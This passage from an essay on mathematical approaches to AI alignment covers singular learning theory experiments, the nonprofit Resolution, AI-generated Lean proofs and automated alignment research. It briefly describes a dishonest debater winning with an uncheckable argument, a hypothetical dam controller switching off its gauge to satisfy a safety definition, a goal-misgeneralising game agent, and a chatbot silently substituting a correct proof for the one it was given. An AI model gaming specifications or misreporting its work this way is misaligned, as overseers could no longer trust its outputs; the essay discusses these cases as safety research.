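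In October 2023 Zhongtian Chen, Murfet and three co-authors studied a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has to store more features than it has dimensions. With two dimensions, the network can arrange its features as the corners of a regular polygon, and each polygon is a place where training can pause. During training, the networks jumped from one arrangement to another with a lower loss and a higher LLC. The Bayesian posterior also moved between these arrangements as the number of examples grew.

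Hoogland and others then tracked the LLC during the training of a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with two layers and about 3 million parameters. The LLC curve divided training into stages, and the network's behaviour changed at about the same times. For instance, it went from predicting common pairs of words to continuing phrases that had appeared earlier in the text. George Wang, with Hoogland, Murfet and others, measured the LLC separately for each attention head, which carries information from earlier words to the current one. Heads with different jobs had differently shaped curves. In both studies the researchers could check the LLC against structures they also found by other methods, but this leaves open whether the LLC alone would have revealed them.

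### Susceptibilities

An LLC curve shows that a component changed, but not which patterns in the data it was responding to. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, therefore measured how a component responds to a small change in the data. They start with the training distribution $q$ and mix in a fraction $h$ of some other data $q'$, such as computer code. The susceptibility is

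$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\,\Delta L].$$

- **$\phi$** is the observable, a number that depends on the weights. For an attention head, it is the rise in the network's loss when only that head's weights move away from their trained values.
- **$\langle\phi\rangle_h$** is the average of $\phi$ over the posterior near the trained network, for data that contain a fraction $h$ of $q'$.
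- **$n\beta$** is the number of examples times the factor that flattens the posterior, as in the LLC estimator. Dividing by it only sets the scale.
- **$\Delta L$** is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data, at the same weights.
- **$\mathrm{Cov}$** is the covariance under the original posterior. It is positive if $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ tend to be high together.

The right-hand side makes the method practical because it doesn't require retraining the network on the new data. Mixing in the new data multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by roughly $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}$, so settings that do badly on the new data become less likely. If $\phi$ tends to be high at those settings, its average falls and $\chi$ is negative. SGLD, the noisy sampler used to estimate the LLC, also supplies the settings.

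The new data can be as little as one token (a word or word-fragment) in one context. Suppose the sampler draws three settings of a head's weights, which raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and that $\Delta L$ for the token is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 at these settings. The covariance is about 0.0013, so $\chi$ is about −0.0013. Changes to the head that harm the network also harm this prediction, which suggests that the head helps make it. Baker and colleagues call a negative value "expression" and a positive value "suppression", because a head with a positive value seems to work against the prediction. They subtract each head's average before interpreting the signs.

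Their experiment used the same small transformer, which has 16 attention heads. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of a range of text collections, calculated each head's susceptibility to each token, and looked for the main directions of variation in the resulting table. One direction picked out the induction circuit, a group of heads that together continue a repeated phrase. For example, if "Prior Art" has already appeared in a document, the circuit helps the network predict "Art" the next time "Prior" appears.

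As a control, Baker and colleagues compared the susceptibilities with two simpler measurements, the loss on each token and the change in that loss when they removed a head. The correlations were very small, so the susceptibilities weren't just another measure of the same thing. But the first direction of variation accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, and was largely common to all tokens, so the differences of interest were in the small remainder. The induction circuit was also already well known.

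### The Pythia models

A network with a low LLC needs little precision in its weights, so it should be possible to round them or otherwise compress the network without doing much damage. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) supports this with a theorem about two-part codes, which describe first a model and then the data with the model's help. The extra length of such a code depends on the LLC. The paper also tested the prediction on Pythia, a family of open language models of many sizes, whose developers also published copies saved during training. LLC estimates correlated closely with how far the models could be compressed, in some cases linearly. The prediction is useful but modest, because rounding the weights is itself a small disturbance of the kind that the estimator applies.

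In *Towards Spectroscopy* (January 2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to look for structure that nobody had specified in advance. They took 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 kinds of text, and calculated how each attention head of Pythia-14M (14 million parameters) responds to each token. This gives every token a list of numbers, one per head. In their theory, the data breaks down into modes, patterns linking kinds of context to kinds of continuation, and a token's list is a weighted sum of the network's responses to these modes. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar lists.

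The researchers linked each token to those with the most similar lists, then searched for groups with few links to tokens outside the group. They found 510 such clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication are in a different cluster from asterisks used to mark italics. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. A language model labelled the clusters and people reviewed the labels. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

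To check that the clusters were not peculiar to one small network, Gordon and colleagues looked at the same groups of tokens in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. The groups still had fewer outside links than random groups of tokens. But when they searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters in each, perhaps because sampling is harder in larger networks. They also compared the small network's 510 clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal activity into parts that are rarely active. The features came from Pythia-70M because none were available for the small network. They found matches for 259 of the clusters.

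The matches are good evidence that susceptibilities pick up real structure. It is less clear whether they pick up anything other methods miss, because earlier researchers had found similar clusters in language models' activations and gradients.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities describe how data affect a network's components, one can try to run the calculation backwards. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, also published in January, collect the averages of several observables in a list $\mu$ and the changes in the weight of each training example in a list $h$. For small changes,

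$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad\text{so}\qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the matrix of susceptibilities, and its pseudoinverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest change in the data that produces the wanted change in the observables. If no change in the data can produce exactly that, $\chi^{\dagger}$ gives the one whose effect comes closest.

Their first target was the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter transformer. They identified the tokens most closely tied to it, then trained new networks in which those tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four networks for each weighting. With a weight of zero, the circuit hardly formed. With weights of two and four, it formed earlier than in the control networks, which had the normal weighting. The control networks usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while networks with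 a weight of four often had three. The method worked as intended, but a network is unlikely to learn to continue repeated phrases if training doesn't reward it for doing so. A simple search for repeated phrases might have found much the same tokens.

The second experiment is harder to explain away. The networks had to classify strings of parentheses as correctly or incorrectly nested, but the training data left out strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. Two rules therefore fit the training data perfectly. The Nested rule checks the order, and the Equal-Count rule only compares the totals. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned.

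Both rules, Nested and Equal-Count, have zero training loss, so a Bayesian learner should prefer the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks to find strings that raised the LLC of one rule more than that of the other, then generated more such strings. "Almost nested" strings would be correctly nested without an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end, and should make the Nested rule more complex. "Almost equal" strings have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and should make the Equal-Count rule more complex. The two rules still classify every added string identically. Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks for each dataset.

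| Training data | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 31.0% |
| With "almost nested" strings | Raise it for Nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.4% |
| With "almost equal" strings | Raise it for Equal-Count | Fell for both, most for Nested | 49.7% |

Adding "almost nested" strings made all 100 networks learn Equal-Count. Adding "almost equal" strings shifted the networks towards Nested as intended, but only about half of them learned it, and the LLC moved opposite to the planned direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the formula holds only for very small changes in the data, and theirs were large. The relative order of the two LLCs still moved the right way, which fits Watanabe's theory.

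### A reward model with nine billion parameters

In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet) applied the method to a practical problem, the tendency of reward models to favour long answers with headings and lists. These models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers use their scores to train chatbots. The bias is present in the data, since people chose the longer answer 56–63% of the time in open datasets, and training amplifies it.

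Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained Google's open model Gemma 2 9B as a reward model. They measured its bias with RM-Bench, a test that presents right and wrong answers in three styles, from short to long and formatted. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy part, the wrong answer does in the Hard part, and the styles match in the Normal part. They used the losses on these three parts as observables. They targeted a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard, calculated a weight for every training pair, and retrained the model. In a second version, they also split the observables by subject, which gave fifteen. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs.

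| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The original model scored below chance on Hard. Reweighting with three observables raised its accuracy there by 14.2 points and lowered it by 14.0 on Easy, shrinking the gap between the two from 45 points to 17. The model relied much less on style but became no better at judging answers overall. The target and the main results both come from RM-Bench, so RewardBench 2 is a more independent check. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly. Using fifteen observables improved overall accuracy on RM-Bench but caused a larger loss on RewardBench 2.

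The closest published method, SteerRM, gained 10.3 points on Hard in its main version and 13.2 at best. It needs no retraining, but it was tested on different models, so the comparison is rough. Reweighting has the advantage that researchers can inspect the weights. When the first version did badly on safety questions that a model ought to answer, Wang and colleagues traced the problem to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this with an ablation. The weights also reduced bias in the 2B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 without being recalculated, and helped somewhat with Llama 3.1 8B, so they seem to capture something about the data as well as about one network.

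This is the largest and most practical application of the programme so far, but it uses less of the theory than the parenthesis experiment. Older methods estimate how training examples affect a model's predictions, and Wang and Murfet had said that patterning differs from them by focusing on internal structure. Here the observables are benchmark losses, so little of that difference remains. Reweighting the same data with the older methods would be a good test of what the posterior adds.

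### Grokking

A network groks when it memorises its training examples early and then, much later, suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies this in networks that add numbers modulo a prime $p$, using one hidden layer of $K$ neurons that each square their input. The four authors derived formulas for the LLC, then estimated it during training from the training data alone.

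With $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, averaged over 100 random starts, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new examples climbed. Training accuracy was already near 100% by then, so the LLC provided information that training accuracy did not. The researchers also tracked the trace of the Hessian, a standard measure of average curvature. It followed the LLC closely until the end of the transition, so it would have given much the same signal during grokking itself. The LLC then kept falling to a plateau, while the trace rose again.

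The formulas fit the experiments only in part. The formula for the final network is $\lambda = K(3p-1)/2$, and the estimates did grow in proportion to $K$ and roughly linearly with $p$. But for this network it gives 80,896, while the formula for the memorising solution gives at most $pK/2$, or 27,136. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the LLC should rise during grokking, not fall. The two values aren't strictly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen, and the paper notes that the final value would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer neurons. The observed fall is thus an experimental finding that the theory does not yet explain.

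### Turing machines with known structure

Interpretations of neural networks are difficult to check because nobody knows for certain how the networks work. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring susceptibilities in simple programs. A Turing machine follows a table that specifies, for each state and each symbol it reads, what to write, where to move and which state comes next. The paper allows a small probability of misreading each entry, so the machine has continuous parameters and a loss that measures how likely it is to give the wrong answer.

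They proved two theorems that relate a machine's design to its table of susceptibilities, under some conditions on the noise. If a machine uses separate sets of intermediate states for the inputs it accepts and the inputs it rejects, certain blocks of the table have rank at most 2, so two patterns are enough to describe each block. If relabelling the symbols and states leaves the machine unchanged, the table has a matching symmetry.

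Snikkers and colleagues then examined 38,019 simple machines that all recognise the same strings, those containing an A or a 0. In this set the converse of the first theorem also held, so one could tell from the ranks alone whether a machine kept its states separate. When they plotted the machines' susceptibilities, machines of the same design tended to lie close together. Since all the machines give the same answers on the test strings, those answers could not have distinguished them.

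The paper also includes a small example where susceptibilities reveal structure that the Hessian misses. This can happen when the loss rises more slowly than a square. With the loss $a^2b^2$, for instance, every second derivative is zero at $a = b = 0$. Susceptibilities can therefore capture more than curvature in principle, but the example does not show whether they do so in a language model.

### An independent test on Pythia-1B

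Three computer scientists at UCLA examined that question in November 2026 in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). They note that others had already applied the LLC and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to the 9B reward model, but nobody had compared the results with a mechanism identified independently in a model of this size.

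They chose bracket matching in Pythia-1B, where the model must predict which of four kinds of closing bracket comes next. The model's top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also valid. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

The model has 128 attention heads and 16 multilayer perceptrons, making 144 components in all. Ji and colleagues removed and altered the components' outputs to find which mattered, without using any SLT. They identified a circuit of 26 components in five stages, which encode each bracket, track which brackets are open, look up the kind of bracket needed, convert this to an answer and adjust the final prediction. When they deleted the part of the signal that tracks open brackets, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting random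 parts of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

They then measured the geometry of all 144 components at all 154 published checkpoints. They moved one component's weights by small random amounts of typical size $r$, relative to the size of the weights, and recorded how far the model's predictions changed. The average change is

$$r^2A + r^4B + \dots,$$

where $A$ is half the trace of the Fisher information matrix, so it measures ordinary curvature, and $B$ is the first term that curvature leaves out.

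For each component, the researchers compared the change in $A$ from one checkpoint to the next with the change in how much the model's predictions depended on that component, which they measured by removing it. The main result was a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 between the two changes, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement in order, and "partial" means that they first adjusted for the model's overall loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

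However, much of the 0.51 correlation reflects a trend that the whole model shares. When the researchers paired each component's curvature with the typical effect of removing a component, rather than the effect of removing that one, the correlation was still 0.50. With the effect of removing a randomly chosen other component, it was 0.26. The timing of changes in curvature is therefore a good guide to when the model as a whole is changing, but a weaker guide to which component is responsible. The 0.51 correlation is also for the Fisher trace, which researchers have long used to judge the importance of parameters, and not for the LLC or susceptibilities.

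### A sampler that moves the weights too far

The LLC is supposed to describe the immediate neighbourhood of a trained network. Ji and colleagues checked how far the standard sampler moves from the trained weights. They ran it twice on each of five components and on the full model, at each of four checkpoints, for 48 runs per setting. They then defined a region where the model's predictions hardly change and counted the runs that ended inside it. In the table, distance is the median final displacement divided by the typical size of a weight. The last column gives the full model's loss on closing brackets at the last checkpoint. The undisturbed model's loss is 1.38.

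| Setting | Distance | Runs ending in the region | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, small steps | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, steps ten times larger | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| The team's own first survey | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Very strong pull towards the trained weights | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The distances are large because noise accumulates. After 160 steps of size 0.00001, noise alone moves each weight by about $\sqrt{0.0016} = 0.04$, which is about three times the size of a typical weight. In the team's first survey, which gave the data very little influence, the sampled networks did about as badly as guessing at random from the whole vocabulary.

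Smaller steps would only delay the problem. With the standard pull, weights in flat directions eventually spread out by about 0.1, which is even further. A pull strong enough to keep them close is thousands of times stronger and overwhelms the data, so the samples contain almost no information about the network. Ji and colleagues therefore restrict the samples to the region directly instead of tuning the sampler.

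With the standard settings and small steps, nearly all the LLC estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. The sampler had in effect trained the model further on brackets, so the loss fell. This happened partly because Pythia was trained on general text and is not at a minimum of the loss on brackets, whereas earlier studies mostly measured the loss that their networks had been trained on. The negative values show that the standard settings can fail badly on a narrow task in a large model, but not that the earlier studies went wrong in the same way.

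The problem matters less for patterning, because networks retrained on the altered data did change as intended, whatever the sampler had measured. The wandering sampler even tracked the gradual growth of the model's information about how far back the last open bracket was (a partial correlation of 0.46), which the local measurements missed. It did not track the changes from one checkpoint to the next (0.02).

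### How much of the signal is ordinary curvature

If curvature were the whole story, the LLC estimate for a component would be

$$\frac12\sum_i \frac{\tau r^2\mu_i}{1+\tau r^2\mu_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$ and $\tau$ plays the role of $n\beta$. A steep direction adds almost one half and a flat one almost nothing. When $\tau$ is small the sum is proportional to the Fisher trace, and when $\tau$ is large it approaches a count of the steep directions.

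Inside the region where predictions hold steady, curvature accounts for nearly all of the estimate. At one high setting of $\tau r^2$, the correction for everything beyond curvature was typically 0.03% of the estimate and below 0.33% in nine cases out of ten. The correction grew over larger distances, reaching 44% for one component early in training, but at those distances samples for components of that kind were leaving the region. Even there, the correction followed a trend common to the whole model and didn't indicate what a component does.

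The count also did not converge. It rose roughly fifteenfold as $\tau r^2$ increased from $10^4$ to $10^6$, because the model has directions of every steepness, with no gap between steep and flat. At these settings a component has no single LLC to report, and estimates are comparable only if they use the same settings.

The LLC estimate did rank the components sensibly at the end of training. It had a correlation of 0.64 with the effect of removing each component, but its correlation with the Fisher trace was 0.997, so the trace would have given practically the same ranking. On brackets in ordinary text, the correlation with the effect of removal fell to 0.16. When displacements were measured in absolute terms instead of relative to the size of the weights, these two correlations with the effect of removal became 0.86 and 0.56. The true LLC doesn't depend on such choices, so this sensitivity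 comes from the estimate.

One finding goes beyond the curvature of single components. Ji and colleagues measured how changing one component alters the model's response to another, and compared this with the extra effect of removing both together. The correlation was weak, about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs, though it recurred on three separate sets of inputs. All of these results come from one model and one artificial task. Larger singular effects could exist elsewhere, but anyone who claims to have found one should now compare it with the Fisher information.

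### Prediction, explanation or control

The evidence is strongest for control. Researchers used susceptibilities to decide how to change the training data, and the retrained networks changed in the intended direction in each of the experiments above. This supports susceptibilities as a tool more than it supports Watanabe's theorems, because the covariance formula holds for regular models as well as singular ones, and only one of the patterning experiments, the one with parentheses, relies on the preference for a low LLC.

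Prediction is more limited. LLC estimates follow stages of training, grokking and compressibility, but in most of these cases researchers already knew what to look for, and for grokking the Hessian provided nearly the same advance signal. A correct prediction, from the LLC alone, that a large model was about to acquire some ability would be more convincing. As for explanation, the Turing-machine theorems show that susceptibilities can reflect how a program works. In language models, the clusters and the induction circuit agree with results from other methods, and the UCLA results suggest that curvature accounts for most of the local signal.

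People outside Timaeus, now part of Resolution, use the tools. The grokking study, by researchers in Pisa, London, Oxford and Dresden, used Timaeus's software package DevInterp, and the UCLA group tested the programme's reference software. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob had already estimated learning coefficients for modular addition in a 2023 hackathon project. These independent applications put singular learning theory at step 4 on the scale of uptake.

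These studies document no case of step 5. None reports that a frontier developer uses the LLC or susceptibilities to train or assess its models, although a developer could do so without publishing it. The reward model started from Google's Gemma 2, but all three researchers who modified it work at Resolution. Gordon and colleagues acknowledged in January that nobody had demonstrated susceptibilities at frontier scale. The largest model in the experiments since then is the 27B version of Gemma 2, which reused weights calculated on the 9B version.

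## 2026: large theory organisations and AI systems that prove theorems

In June 2026 researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute founded a nonprofit much larger than either group. They first called it Sequent and later renamed it Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, leads Resolution's research. He has also worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Murfet is among the founders. The founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

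### Resolution's argument for theory

AI companies mostly test models in situations they control and fix the faults they find. Resolution calls this approach reactive because it gives no principled way to predict when a fix will stop working. A superintelligent system would carry out long tasks in the outside world, and developers could not safely test it there beforehand.

Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that theory is one way to study an AI system with superhuman abilities before it exists. Researchers can model such a system mathematically and ask whether a method of supervising it would still work. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges, in the hope that honesty is the winning strategy.

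Beth Barnes found a problem with debate in experiments at OpenAI that used people as the debaters. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument in which neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater might be sure there was one but could not show the judge where it was. The problem is easy to express in theory, and Irving knows of no good solution. He also said that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that this kind of supervision works.

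Resolution hopes to gain a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn and to prove asymptotic guarantees. An asymptotic guarantee is a theorem that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low given enough training time and data. Such theorems exist for some reinforcement-learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to change that. It plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. As with MIRI's early results, researchers may learn little about any particular system from such a theorem.

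The founders list five areas they would like to cover:

- **Scalable oversight:** debate and other ways for AI systems to help people supervise AI systems.
- **Learning theory:** singular learning theory and other theories of deep learning.
- **Heuristic arguments:** the kind of estimate that ARC works on.
- **Game theory:** agent foundations, open-source game theory and the design of incentives.
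- **Personas:** how a model's character varies during training and use.

Three of the five areas include programmes that began in mathematics, though the list names neither infra-Bayesianism nor category theory. The founders expect partial results in one area to fill gaps in another. For example, game theory might show that debate has a safe equilibrium, but that result would be useless if training never reached the equilibrium. Learning theory would be needed to determine whether it does.

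The founders also admit that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. This agrees with the scale of uptake, on which no programme has reached step 5. They propose a large organisation, which can pay for engineers, for AI systems that do much of the research, and for security good enough that companies might share unreleased models. They acknowledge that it can also leave other groups short of experienced staff, and they don't plan to train beginners.

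### A $160 million grant

Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. The base amount is $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to others. The remaining $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the research needs. The money will pay for AI systems that help with reasoning and for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs.

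Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 after a long review. Its new grant to Resolution is 320 times as large and took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Unlike MIRI in 2016, Resolution had a theory that its researchers had already applied to networks with billions of parameters. The size of the grant also reflects how much more money there now is in AI safety, and how little time the founders think is left.

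### Recruiting mathematicians

In a survey dated 13 September 2026, Levine tries to bring individual mathematicians into alignment research. He distinguishes artisanal mathematicians, who value proofs for their beauty and the understanding they give, from industrial ones, who work with AI and often produce machine-checked proofs. He invites both to become "civic" mathematicians, who choose problems for their benefit to society. The survey has eight open problems, arranged by field so that readers can start with their own.

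One of them simplifies the video game in which an agent learned to move right instead of going to the coin. The simplified game has one dimension, and the coin is at the right-hand end in all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of training episodes. The task is to calculate the probability that a two-layer network learns the wrong rule. For linear policies, a theorem already gives the answer, which depends on how the game is encoded and not on the random starting weights. For networks of finite width, the problem is open even with two neurons and $\varepsilon = 0$. A mathematician could start on it without any background in AI safety, although a solution would still be far from predicting anything about a language model.

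The best-known recruit, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 for his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture. According to BetaKit, he then announced that he would leave for OpenAI to work on AI safety. He had co-written a paper the year before about futures in which AI kills most or all of humanity, and he thought a machine-learning lab was the best place to work on the problem. Resolution's founders, by contrast, chose to stay independent because they think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that outsiders can more easily speak up if alignment turns out to be very hard.

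Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared the appointment to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. The joke depends on the assumption that a great mathematician's talent is for proving theorems, which AI systems were also becoming good at by then.

### Proofs too long to read

On 8 September OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In October the company published more than 700 further manuscripts. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that the manuscripts came from a model given roughly 4,000 problems. Many, but not all, have Lean versions, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of those without one could contain errors.

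On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and no proof in ordinary mathematical language. The next day the organisation that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* in the Hindustan Times. Programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

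Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement correctly expresses the famous problem. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* said that checking the statement could take weeks. It took a day because Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's version.

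Alpöge says he steered the project towards an approach he found promising, which built on a 1969 proof of a similar result. Claude then worked out crucial steps, and he admits that he is not yet expert in them. No human yet fully understands the proof. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

### A paper and a Lean proof that do not match

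The Navier–Stokes result has both a paper and a Lean proof, and one might expect them to contain the same argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that they don't. One step of the proof solves an auxiliary equation $N\varphi = F$ and limits the size of the solution's derivatives in terms of those of $F$. With $\lVert G\rVert_{C^r}$ for the largest value reached by $G$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$, the two versions are

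$$\text{Paper: } \lVert \varphi\rVert_{C^m} \le C_m \lVert F\rVert_{C^{m+4}}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \lVert \varphi\rVert_{C^m} \le K_m \lVert F\rVert_{C^{m+5}}.$$

The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of $F$. The two arguments sum different infinite series. The paper and the Lean file also prove different bounds on a quantity involving pressure, using different methods.

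In a simpler example, Bastounis and colleagues gave an OpenAI chatbot a false proof of a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and they asked the chatbot to write that proof in Lean. The chatbot instead used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid Lean proof. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original proof was right.

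They don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, so the theorem is probably correct. But mathematicians who want to learn from the paper, or reuse one of its lemmas, still have to check it themselves.

### What remains scarce when proofs are cheap

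For alignment, a mistake in the statement is more dangerous than a mismatch between two proofs. *Lean Atlas* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that translates "3/2 = 1.5" into Lean without specifying the kind of number. Lean may then treat the numbers as whole numbers, so the statement becomes 3/2 = 1, which is true for whole-number division, and Lean accepts a proof of it. *AIProver* (2026) therefore uses Lean to check that a proof is valid and complete, and a separate judge to check that the theorem is the intended one.

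Mathematicians have had an agreed statement of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, but there is no agreed statement of what it means for an AI system to be safe. Suppose the engineers at the dam define "the valley stays dry" as "the gauge in the valley never reads above two metres", and their model of the dam allows the controller to switch the gauge off. A controller that switches it off satisfies the definition even if the valley floods, and Lean would accept the proof. A better theorem prover would find this proof sooner, but it would not fix the definition.

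Proofs that are easy to produce would still be useful. The claim that a program has no exploitable flaw covers every possible input, so no finite number of tests can establish it. Kang and Kim prove that this limit applies however good an AI system is at searching for flaws. If the system must stop after a computable number of attempts, there are infinitely many unsafe programs in which it finds no flaw. A proof can cover every input, but someone must first define what counts as a flaw.

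If AI makes proofs easy to produce, the scarce skills are choosing definitions, choosing what to prove, and checking that a formal statement means what people intended. Resolution largely agrees, and suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Tools can reduce the checking. *Lean Atlas* includes one that starts from a chosen theorem and discards everything used only in its proof. A person must still read the remaining definitions and decide whether they describe the real system.

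### Whether AI can automate alignment research

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) ask what could go wrong if AI agents did most alignment research and did not try to sabotage it. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is correct, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Proving a mathematical result is one of their examples of a crisp task. Deciding what a result implies about the safety of a new model is fuzzy, and people are often systematically wrong about it.

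This supports the list of scarce skills, but also makes the list less reassuring for mathematicians who hope to supply them. AI agents learn to produce work that people approve of, so their remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. A subtly wrong definition could easily be one of these, and Lean would not catch it. Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones, or use concepts that people cannot follow.

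Bowkis and colleagues add that combining results is another difficult skill. Suppose ten theorems each support the safety of a model, and each has a 30% chance of resting on an assumption that is false for that model. The chance that all ten fail is about six in a million if the assumptions are independent, but 30% if all ten theorems rest on the same one. The overall assessment could therefore be badly overconfident even if every proof is correct. In most sciences, later experiments would expose such an error, but here the first sign might be the behaviour of a dangerous system already in use.

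Most experiments so far concern the easier kind of task. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success with failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. It covers only ten such failures, and cites Bowkis and colleagues' warning that such results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

Irving and Jacob Pfau, who wrote the Bowkis paper with two others, later helped found Resolution, whose plans depend heavily on automation. Their safeguard against false results is to check theory against experiments, so that an error has to get past both. They concede that even a formal proof will not give them full confidence, because it will be about a simplified model.

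### An alignment theorem proved with AI

The work on FairBot is a small test of these claims. AI found the gap in Critch's argument, seven years after a logic journal published the argument, and wrote most of the later Lean code. This is good evidence that AI can make existing alignment theory more reliable.

The choice of definitions mattered as much. Levine notes that the first version of Critch's theorem proved in Lean used a proof system made for the purpose. It therefore did not settle what happens in a standard one. The November paper used a version of PA instead. Real AI systems rarely see each other's weights, so Duclaux and colleagues also had to redefine what each program knows about its opponent to bring the theory closer to them. Lean can check what follows from this definition, but not whether the definition describes two language models well.

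Choosing what to prove may not remain a task for humans alone. In July one of Anthropic's models wrote about 200 pages of open problems for Levine in one night. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check that the problems were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety, and those that passed became the start of a public list. Relevance to safety is a fuzzy criterion in Bowkis and colleagues' sense, and here an AI system applied it. Resolution believes that machines don't yet have the judgement of the best researchers but can acquire it, and plans to collect data on how its experts choose problems so that models can learn from them.

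## Competing explanations of the difference in uptake

Of the six programmes, only heuristic arguments (step 3 on the scale of uptake) and singular learning theory (step 4) have been applied to trained networks. At least five things could explain the difference. A theory may yield a quantity that people can estimate on a real network, or it may be about trained networks instead of ideal agents. It may have been mature before alignment researchers took it up. Someone may have worked in both fields and translated between them. The programme may also have had more money and time. The table covers the three explanations easiest to judge.

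| Programme | Step | Quantity to estimate on a network | About trained networks | Mature beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provability logic | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Logical induction | 2 | No | No | No |
| Infra-Bayesianism | 2 | Not yet | No | Partly |
| Category theory | 2 | Yes, but engineers already had it | Partly | Yes |
| Heuristic arguments | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singular learning theory | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

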